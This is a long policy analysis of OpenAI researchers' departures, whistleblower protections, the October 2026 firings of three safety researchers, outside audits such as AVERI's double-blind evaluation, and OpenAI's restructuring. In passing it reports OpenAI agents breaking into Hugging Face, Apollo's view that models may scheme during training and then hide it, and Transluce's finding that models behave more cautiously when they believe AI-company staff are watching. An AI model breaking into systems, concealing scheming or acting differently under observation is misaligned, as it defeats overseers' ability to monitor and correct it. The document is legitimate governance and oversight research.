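Sayidali and colleagues do not mention that the act also protects employees who report violations of it, a protection that may matter more. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that skips a test promised in its framework breaks the law. An employee can report this without predicting any deaths. If OpenAI now skipped a review that its framework required, as Microsoft skipped the safety board's review before the Bing trial in India, staff could report it on that ground alone.

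The act covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Rosie Campbell's work on tests for dangerous capabilities would probably have qualified her. An economist at the same company who learned that managers were withholding a forecast of job losses would probably not be protected, because of both her job and the subject of her report. Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem. The act does not protect them if they go to a newspaper or a nonprofit.

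Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for a covered employee to win. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

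Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect AI workers in private companies who report wrongdoing, under a standard like the one for federal employees, and would also cover reports of dangers to national security. It would make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against such reports, bar forced arbitration of disputes, and let workers who win their claims recover double back pay and legal fees.

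In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress passes the defence bill every year. Neither version had become law when they wrote in August. Grassley's original bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, when the current term ends, though he could introduce it again.

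| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17(a) | Anyone | Possible securities violations, to the SEC | In force |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal government employees | Illegal acts, or a substantial and specific danger | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees of frontier developers who work on critical safety risks | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | In force since January 2026 |
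| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI workers in private companies | Illegal acts, or a substantial and specific danger | Not law in August 2026 |

Even the federal bill would not clearly have covered what the researchers said when they left OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo predicted that the company would behave irresponsibly near AGI, which is a substantial danger but not a very specific one. Krueger's complaints about documentation and accountability were more specific, but a court might not have considered those problems a danger. Both also spoke to the public, whereas these laws are written mainly for people who report concerns to officials or managers.

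### The companies' own policies

AIWI says OpenAI's hotline opened in April 2024, about two months before the open letter, but Kwon told the senators it opened in March. Kwon's date is more reliable because he gave it in writing on behalf of the company that ran the line. Either way, the hotline opened before Vox reported on OpenAI's exit papers in May, so the company did not create it in response to the scandal.

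AIWI also gives two dates, April and October 2024, for the publication of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. October is more likely. When OpenAI put the policy on its website, it noted that it "has long had" one, so the April date may refer to the internal version, or else to the hotline.

OpenAI expanded the policy in January 2026. It tells employees how to raise concerns, prohibits retaliation, and states that they may report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI found three weaknesses. The ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise that employees cannot enforce. OpenAI does not rule out using attorney-client privilege to withhold an investigation's results from the person who complained. It is also unclear how independent complaint handlers are of the company's lawyers, personnel staff and executives, some of whom may be the subject of the complaint.

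Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. When people began discussing this publicly in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's memo to its former staff. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns. This commitment was narrower than OpenAI's release, which covered criticism on any subject.

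The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rates companies on whether their agreements could block safety-related whistleblowing. According to AIWI, as of January 2026 Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 because it states explicitly that such agreements cannot be used that way. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0. OpenAI was, however, the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish these policies, with Kokotajlo's support, so it has a reason to treat publication as important. The scores are a fair guide to companies' written policies, but they don't show how companies treat employees who rely on them.

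### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a company statement that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

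The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning, and both had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had let two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of that incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang worked on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. As an intern on the policy research team in 2019, she had co-written a report on trustworthy AI with Brundage and Krueger.

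OpenAI's reasons seem to have differed from person to person. Korbak wrote that someone at the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, explained that Wang had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

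OpenAI denied punishing three employees it had fired for speaking up. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to the company, all three had violated policies more than once and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader had written in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and had strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations, which included continued work with outside auditors. OpenAI repeated its defence on X, citing a "thorough investigation" and "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

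*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter by twenty House Democrats about the case. According to the letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. A company that lets outsiders investigate a security incident has a legitimate reason to want a record of what its staff tell them. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and the setting does not show that anyone sent a secret. It may also have erased messages that could have cleared the researchers.

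The Right to Warn principles only partly fit this case. The right to publish secrets covers disclosure to the public after other processes have failed, but the reported accusation was about private contact with a safety group. The principle of open criticism lets staff take concerns to an independent organisation if they protect trade secrets. Korbak and Balesni say they protected them, while OpenAI says sensitive information was mishandled, so the dispute is about what counted as sensitive and who had the authority to decide. The letter doesn't settle either question, and Wang's access to an executive's inbox is largely a separate matter.

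Careful researchers will say less to an outside investigator if they have to guess what they may share, and the investigation will suffer. The company also can't assure anyone that information will stay confidential if each researcher decides alone. Still, telling an investigator too much would normally do far less harm than publishing it, because OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood see internal records. Clear written rules would help both sides. The three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while Korbak was working on it. OpenAI could respond by publishing the rules with their dates, which would not reveal anything the three had shared.

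SB 53 would probably not protect employees for contacting METR or Redwood, since neither is a public authority. It could still help any of the three who had reported a serious danger internally and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal.

The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

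Their letter also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. A last-resort right to go public is most useful in cases like this, because the employees had already raised the problem internally, the executives had a commercial reason to dismiss it, and disclosing only that monitoring was inadequate would not have taught anyone how to make a weapon.

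## Whether policy research is better done outside the company

Brundage left OpenAI partly because he thought he could do better policy research elsewhere, but in the same essay he advised most people to consider working there. He now runs an institute that advocates outside audits of AI companies, which require the companies' private information. Leaving gave him freedom and credibility but took away his inside access, and how much that loss matters depends on the research.

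### Being independent and being right

A policy researcher is independent of a company to the extent that the company can't affect her pay, her job, her access to information or what she publishes. A professor who needs a company's data is less independent of it than one who doesn't.

Independence makes it easier for researchers to be honest and to be believed, but it doesn't make them right. An academic who has never seen an unreleased model is free to say anything about it but may know very little, and an employee who has used it may describe it correctly even if nobody believes them.

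Suppose an insider and an outsider each make 100 claims about AI policy. The insider is right about 90 of them, and officials act on 30 per cent of what she says. The outsider is right about 70, and officials act on 60 per cent. If officials can't tell correct claims from wrong ones, they will act on 27 correct claims and 3 wrong ones from the insider, and on 42 correct and 18 wrong ones from the outsider. The outsider therefore produces 15 more good decisions and 15 more bad ones. If a bad decision does as much harm as a good one does good, the two researchers are equally useful. If it does more harm than that, the insider is more useful.

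### Brundage's argument for leaving

The reasons in Brundage's farewell essay amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Working closely with colleagues every day biases a researcher's judgement of their company.
2. Outsiders reasonably discount policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.
3. People often dismiss warnings of urgency as hype when they come from industry.
4. There is enough public information to work with.

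If all four are true, a researcher who leaves gains judgement and credibility and loses little knowledge. Brundage drew this conclusion only for "some kinds of policy research".

Some people who audit companies support the first premise. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objected that auditors with a desk and a badge would go to staff drinks and find it hard to criticise their new friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). If outside evaluators risk losing their independence this way, someone who has worked at a company for six years is probably at greater risk.

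But researchers outside companies can also be biased by their colleagues, donors and readers. A researcher at a charity that exists to reduce AI risk may find it awkward to conclude that the risk is small. Brundage acknowledged that both academic and commercial incentives skew research on AI progress. He also expected some people to dismiss him because of his many connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. Leaving a company exchanges one set of biases for another. This can still help the public if most experts on a subject work for companies, because people with different biases are more likely to catch each other's mistakes.

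Outsiders have good reason to discount claims they must take on trust, such as a company's assurance that a safeguard works, but much less reason to discount an argument they can check. If an OpenAI economist shows that a tax on computing power would raise less money than a tax on profits, anyone can check the arithmetic. When an insider argues for a rule that would cost her employer money, readers also have some reason to think she means it, and she loses that advantage if she leaves. The advantage is limited, since a large company may welcome a costly rule that its smaller rivals can't afford.

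Events since 2024 largely support what Brundage said about hype. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their six-month predictions held up well if read as meaning six to 18 months. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) expected far too little progress. The score covers only one period of fast progress, when any optimist would have looked good. Still, it was mostly a mistake to dismiss the industry's warnings in those months.

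Independence from AI companies may not do much to win readers' trust, though. Todd co-founded a careers charity and doesn't speak for an AI company, but many readers said his March 2025 forecast repeated chief executives' hype. He later judged the forecast too cautious.

The premise about public information is the weakest of the four. Brundage accepted that he would lose some access, but thought there was plenty of public evidence to justify urgency. He also wrote in 2024 that there was no large gap between what AI companies had and what the public could use.

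Kokotajlo's recent forecasts are a good test, because he now makes them from outside as head of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. In April 2026 he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI so useful for programming that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. The update relied mainly on public evidence, such as published measurements of the length of coding tasks the newest models could complete.

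A bigger change followed in November, when the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was doing part of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. METR's report was the biggest reason the whole team now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

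Kokotajlo had thought for years that the matter was urgent, and he didn't need inside information to conclude that. But if METR is right, some of the best-informed outsiders had badly misjudged the pace of work inside one company. Brundage's premise therefore holds for a researcher who wants to persuade legislators to act soon, but not for one who has to tell them how much time they have.

Outsiders can ask for access, but the company usually sets the terms. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

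### The case for staying

Dean Ball, who now leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, moved in the opposite direction from Brundage. He was an adviser to Brundage's institute when it launched in January 2026 and joined OpenAI that July. Ball wrote that his ideas about how AI companies govern themselves were "hopelessly abstract" and would stay so until he worked inside one. He added that this reflected his own career and that other people could do good policy work from outside.

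Ball had already worked in the White House and at a think tank, while Brundage had spent six years at OpenAI, so each moved to get what he lacked. Knowledge of a company's methods also goes out of date, so a former employee is probably most useful to the public in the first few years after leaving. There will be no recent former employees later unless other people take jobs inside companies now.

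Ball tried to keep his independence as well. He accepted the job on condition that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book. He named exceptions for lawsuits, future products and other confidential plans, which include some of the subjects readers would most like an insider to discuss. OpenAI also pays his salary. A junior researcher whom OpenAI had not approached would struggle to negotiate the same terms.

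Access matters most when the evidence disappears before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a model may start scheming partway through training and then learn to hide it or stop, as MINT Research explains. Someone who tests only the finished model would miss this, whereas an employee could examine the earlier versions. Outsiders sometimes get the better view, however. The nonprofit Transluce found that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to staff of an AI company, Krywko reports. The effects were small on average, but a company's own testers may therefore see slightly better behaviour than its customers do.

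Staff can also influence how the company releases its models. Brundage wrote that culture matters especially at AI companies because regulation leaves many decisions to the people who work there. He thought every role at OpenAI mattered, and that each product release affected norms and later regulation. He considered work on safety, security and sharing the benefits particularly valuable, but also encouraged people who build models and products to use their influence. A good example is his teams' external red teaming programme, which an outsider could have recommended but OpenAI needed someone inside to run.

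In his farewell message, Brundage warned colleagues that OpenAI would not make the right decisions if they gave in to "groupthink". His own exit removed one of the people most willing to object. The Obsolete Newsletter describes a dilemma for anyone in his position. A public warning puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but it also discourages other safety-minded people from joining. Losing those recruits matters little if the company's leaders would have ignored them anyway, but if the leaders are open to persuasion, the warning may leave fewer people to persuade them. The person leaving may find it hard to judge which is true, because leaders tend to look immovable to someone whose advice they have just rejected.

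Brundage thought policy research was more likely than safety or security work to benefit from moving outside the company. He didn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that policy researchers who recommend a law have to convince legislators, who will want to know who pays them. A security engineer can protect a model by changing the company's systems, whether or not the public trusts her. Brundage still wanted some people inside the company to push for good policy positions, and some safety research to be independent.

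What people did after leaving OpenAI roughly fits his view. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who both did technical work at OpenAI, are now at Anthropic, according to AIWI, and John Schulman also went to Anthropic. Kokotajlo, Krueger, Brundage, Campbell and O'Keefe all chose nonprofits or independent work. The numbers are small, and part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, since few nonprofits can afford to train large models.

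### Whether policy staff lend the company cover

Some critics think conscientious people should leave because their presence makes a company look more careful than it is. If outsiders see respected policy researchers at OpenAI, they may assume that its executives take the researchers' advice. If the executives don't, the researchers reduce the pressure for regulation without reducing the danger. This can happen even if the researchers don't intend it and their research is excellent.

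To support this charge, a critic would have to show that the company used the researchers to reassure people, that the reassurance worked, and that executives ignored the researchers' advice when it mattered. A memo advising against a launch that went ahead unchanged would support the last claim, while a launch that the company postponed because its policy staff objected would weaken it.

The best evidence from OpenAI concerns technical staff. OpenAI got good publicity as soon as it promised computing power to the Superalignment team, but according to later reporting, the team received very little of the computing power it was promised.

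The evidence about Brundage's teams is more mixed. If he is right that they drove the first system cards and started external red teaming, OpenAI acted on some of their ideas. But these practices also make a company look careful, so a critic could use them to support the charge. Brundage's unpublished advice to the board would be more useful evidence.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo's best-known work since leaving is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how AI might develop over the following few years. The title refers to the year he and his coauthors thought most likely for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They wrote the story one period at a time and gave it two endings, one in which companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. They list "experience at OpenAI" among their sources, along with trends, war games and comments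 from experts, so the scenario is partly a product of Kokotajlo's two years inside the company.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events in February 2026 and found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the pace described. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July. At that pace, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take 16 months. Forecasters who grade themselves can choose flattering measures, but these two also published an alternative method that gave a higher score and said they thought it less reliable. In November the team calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

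Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the scenario, which shows that it reached at least one senior official but not that it changed policy.

The group has also moved from forecasts to recommendations. It published *AI 2040: Plan A* and a proposal for US regulation, both mentioned in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and in November it called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. OpenAI would probably not have let a governance researcher on its staff publish that. But insiders can make similar proposals if they are senior enough. Two months earlier, Amodei had urged the whole industry to slow down, but he runs his company, so he did not need a manager's approval.

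### Brundage's auditing institute

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. It promotes auditing, in which an outside body checks an AI company's claims about safety and security and compares its practices with a standard. *The Launch of AVERI* includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of auditing. Brundage had left OpenAI believing that public information was enough to show that AI policy was urgent, but it isn't enough to show whether a particular company keeps its promises.

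AVERI launched with a paper, written with dozens of co-authors, that sets out four levels of assurance. The first resembles the limited outside tests that companies already arrange, and the fourth would be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. Auditors would examine companies as well as individual models, an idea Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*.

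AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, towards a goal of $13 million that would cover 14 staff for two years, according to Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. No donor provides more than half of its funding. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance and would benefit if audits became common. Others are current and former non-executive employees of AI companies. AVERI refuses cash from AI companies and their executives, but accepts free use of models from six firms, including OpenAI. Brundage has therefore accepted some of the kinds of support that OpenAI offered him in 2024. The free access is worth less to AVERI than a salary was to Brundage, but it comes from companies that AVERI may want to criticise.

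AVERI needed a company's help to get its most concrete result so far. In the summer of 2026 it tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in a sealed computing environment. Google and AVERI first approved the software. AVERI then supplied encrypted test questions and Google supplied the encrypted model, so that neither could see what the other had supplied. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that Google can't prepare a model for questions it hasn't seen. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the answers either.

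The method could allow audits that companies would otherwise refuse for fear of losing their secrets. But AVERI had to accept that it could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped verify that the environment was secure. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and the public got a description of the method without a safety score, MINT Research reports. Google could therefore advertise its openness to outside testing without revealing how the model performed. Independent researchers, like those inside a company, can thus help shield it from criticism. This weakness is forgivable in the first trial of a method but would not be in a routine audit.

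AVERI also endorsed the bill that became Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must pay for an audit and publish a summary.

How much credit AVERI deserves for the law is unclear. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from Crowell & Moring, notes that OpenAI also endorsed it, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had initially passed a similar requirement. New York's final law, without the requirement, dates from December 2025, so legislators had considered mandatory audits before AVERI's public launch. Brundage had proposed third-party auditing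 years earlier, in the report on trustworthy AI that he wrote with Krueger and others while at OpenAI, so he was evidently free to publish the idea as an employee. Leaving gave him time to work on it and a better position from which to ask for a law that binds his former employer.

An audit also has to change what a company does. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible-AI work at Meta, argued in November that outside testing alone won't make the most capable models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An auditor can report a missing safeguard, but someone at the company has to build it.

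Brundage sits on the EU AI Act's Scientific Panel, according to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*. He could not have held this position at OpenAI, because the Act requires the panel's members to be independent of AI providers. The panel advises the European officials who enforce the rules for general-purpose models and can alert them to serious risks.

### Krueger, Campbell and the path not taken

Krueger is an independent researcher and a volunteer at Evitable. She supports people who resist the race to build and spread ever more powerful AI, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Gretchen Krueger*. OpenAI exists to build AGI, so it could hardly employ someone to do this, however relaxed its rules on publishing. The effects of her support are difficult to measure because any visible success would be credited to other people's campaigns.

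Campbell is managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness and welfare. Leaving OpenAI let her continue her work on digital sentience, a closely related subject for which she saw no place at the company. Eleos still depends on AI companies for access to their models, and it plans to build relationships with them, according to MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*. At least one company, Anthropic, has cooperated by including an assessment by Eleos in the May 2025 system card for its Claude Opus 4 model.

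This work shows what the four could do outside OpenAI, but not whether they would have done more good by staying. That depends partly on what would have happened without them. OpenAI probably lost little of Campbell's research on sentience when she left, because it had already closed the team that supported it. It may have lost more when Brundage left, since he had access to the board and OpenAI named no successor. If the four had stayed, somebody else might still have written a scenario like *AI 2027* or founded an auditing institute, perhaps a year or two later.

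The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to compare policy research inside and outside the company. If Brundage had stayed and kept raising internal deployment, he might have got OpenAI to monitor its test agents properly. But executives reportedly set aside a warning two employees gave them about it.

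## Outside trust in OpenAI's policy work after the departures

Brundage expected people to believe him more readily once OpenAI no longer paid him. It is harder to tell whether people now believe the company's own policy researchers less. Since 2024, legislators, state officials and outside researchers have demanded more documents and access, and five of the seven policy researchers who left that year have backed a legal argument against OpenAI. But the distrust also has causes largely unrelated to the resignations, such as doubts about Altman's honesty, the company's lobbying and the break-in at Hugging Face.

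### Whose trust, and how to measure it

Outside trust is the willingness of people outside the company to rely on its policy claims and research without checking them. A legislator's aide may copy a definition from an OpenAI proposal into a bill, a regulator may accept the company's account of a safety test, and an economist may build on figures from ChatGPT's records that she cannot reproduce. Most people never read any of this, so their trust in OpenAI is mainly trust in its products and chief executive.

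Demands for documents are the easiest sign of distrust to find, and members of Congress sent OpenAI three sets of them in the summer of 2024. But people also check more when a mistake would do more damage. Suppose an aide thinks one in 50 of OpenAI's claims is wrong, and checking a claim takes $1,000 of staff time. If a wrong claim would do $20,000 of damage, the expected loss from not checking is $400, so checking isn't worthwhile. If it would do $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $20,000, so she should check even though she trusts the company just as much. AI became far more powerful between 2024 and 2026, so some of the extra checking would have happened even if nobody had resigned.

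Independent ratings also exist, but they grade disclosure. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models. The company had said only that the data came from public information, partners, users and human trainers. Like the ratings of whistleblowing policies, this score assesses what a company has written down and doesn't measure whether anyone believes OpenAI's policy research.

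A survey could measure trust in OpenAI's policy work directly, for instance by asking the same legislative aides every year how often they check an OpenAI claim before using it. Polls of the general public are a poor substitute. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that Americans have become more negative about AI and data centres, but someone who objects to a data centre near her house may have no opinion about compute governance.

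The best measure of researchers' trust in OpenAI may be how often they use its statements as evidence. Even professional evaluators do this. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the material OpenAI supplied included its own answers to a risk questionnaire. Counting such cases before and after 2024 would be more informative than counting angry letters, since people can complain about a source and still use it.

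### Whether the departures justify a discount

Critics who think the departures should lower outsiders' trust in OpenAI's policy work can argue as follows:

1. The people best placed to judge that work left.
2. They left because the company constrained their work or ignored it.
3. The people and projects that remain are less independent.
4. Outsiders should therefore give OpenAI's policy work less weight than before.

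Brundage, who had led both policy research teams, was well informed, but well-informed people also stayed. Sarah Shoker, who had led the Geopolitics Team, remained until June 2025 and Joshua Achiam until July 2026, and Pamela Mishkin's economists kept working after the AGI Readiness team closed. Their staying was some evidence in the company's favour, but it was fairly weak because people also stay for pay, colleagues and unvested equity. It became weaker as Shoker and Achiam left.

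The second premise fits some of the seven much better than others. Kokotajlo had urged Altman to change priorities and thought he was ignored, and Brundage found the limits on publishing too tight. O'Keefe gave no clear reason. Brundage's praise for OpenAI also was sincere. He advised most of his readers to consider working there, which he would have been unlikely to do if he thought the company made good policy work impossible.

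Most of the evidence for the third premise comes from the economists, some of whom reportedly left because OpenAI had become more guarded about bad news. Dean Ball is free to publish his newsletter without approval, which is evidence against the premise, but only in his case.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also apply to papers published before the departures. Brundage had helped write OpenAI's rules on publication review, so the departures drew attention to limits that already existed. A reader who now trusts 2025 papers less because of publication review should also trust 2022 papers less, including those by the people who resigned. The departures are a reason to trust later work less than earlier work only to the extent that review became stricter or fewer people were left inside to object to it. WIRED's reporting suggests that this happened in economics, but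 there is much less evidence about other subjects.

### The brief and the letter on restructuring

In 2025 OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. According to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025), it had to finish by the end of the year to secure the full $40 billion investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was already suing over its change from a charity into a business.

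That April, twelve former employees asked the judge to accept an amicus brief, an argument from people who are not parties to a case. Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the Right to Warn signatories, filed the request. In the brief, the former employees accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had drawn them to the company. Six of them had done policy or governance research: Adler, Campbell, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Ngo and Girish Sastry. Of the seven such researchers known to have left in 2024, only Brundage and O'Keefe did not take part.

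Campbell and Ngo signed the brief even though they had written fairly warm farewells, which shows that a farewell reveals little about a person's view of a later decision. The twelve signatories knew what OpenAI had told them about the nonprofit when it recruited them, so they were good witnesses on that point. They had no special knowledge of whether the law allowed the restructuring.

Less than two weeks later, more than 30 people sent an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, signed it with nine former OpenAI employees. Five of the nine (Adler, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry) had also joined the brief, and all of them except Hilton had worked on policy or governance. In total, 16 former employees joined the brief, signed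 the letter or did both.

The letter's signatories thought no price could justify the nonprofit giving up control of OpenAI. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had already objected to the plan, mainly because it wanted the nonprofit to receive fair market value for whatever it gave up. The signatories' objection was that the nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, and a rich charity with no say over OpenAI could not stop a dangerous launch. They argued that giving up control would "violate the special fiduciary duty owed to the nonprofit's beneficiaries", who are the public, and would take away the two attorneys general's power to protect those beneficiaries.

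OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the nonprofit would be strengthened and grow as the business grew. This answered the coalition but hardly addressed the argument about control. The spokesperson also compared the planned structure to that of Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group behind the letter pointed out that none of its former OpenAI signatories worked there. The spokesperson may have meant the people behind the brief.

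In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It completed a revised restructuring in October, after the attorneys general obtained commitments about safety and governance. They evidently did not want to rely on OpenAI's assurances alone. It is unclear how much the former employees influenced them, since the coalition and others were also pressing them. But the signatories could tell state officials what the company had promised its staff, which few other critics knew firsthand.

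### The trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* presents it as a contest over whether either man would put AI safety ahead of money and control. Altman rejected the charge that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", and testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. He said Musk himself had wanted to control OpenAI and pass that control to his children. Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman held a stake, and quoted former colleagues who doubted his honesty. Altman said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

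The advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI after the deadline set by the statute of limitations, and the judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

Most of the testimony concerned Altman. The former colleagues whom Musk's lawyers quoted against him, Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, had been executives or directors. Of the seven people who left policy roles, only Campbell gave testimony that attracted much attention. She described the closure of a team and a company that had become more focused on products.

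### Lobbying and Brockman's donations

People who have never read OpenAI's research may still know its policy proposals. In April 2026 the company published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that the paper's ideas included a public wealth fund, faster construction of the electricity grid and social programmes that could respond quickly to upheaval.

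Critics compared OpenAI's industrial policy paper with its conduct over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill it had urged the governor to veto in 2024. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* points out how much the paper overlaps with the bill. The bill called for outside audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and the paper proposes "auditing regimes", "incident reporting" and broader access to AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* goes further and calls the paper an exercise in "corporate reputation management".

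The first of these commentaries allows for a sympathetic reading, in which OpenAI objected mainly to a state making the rules. The company's later positions only partly support this reading. In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) endorsed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits, and presented these state laws as a path towards a federal framework. So by then it was willing to accept state rules, at least temporarily. It may have changed its mind about the substance, or preferred these laws because they are milder than SB 1047 in some respects.

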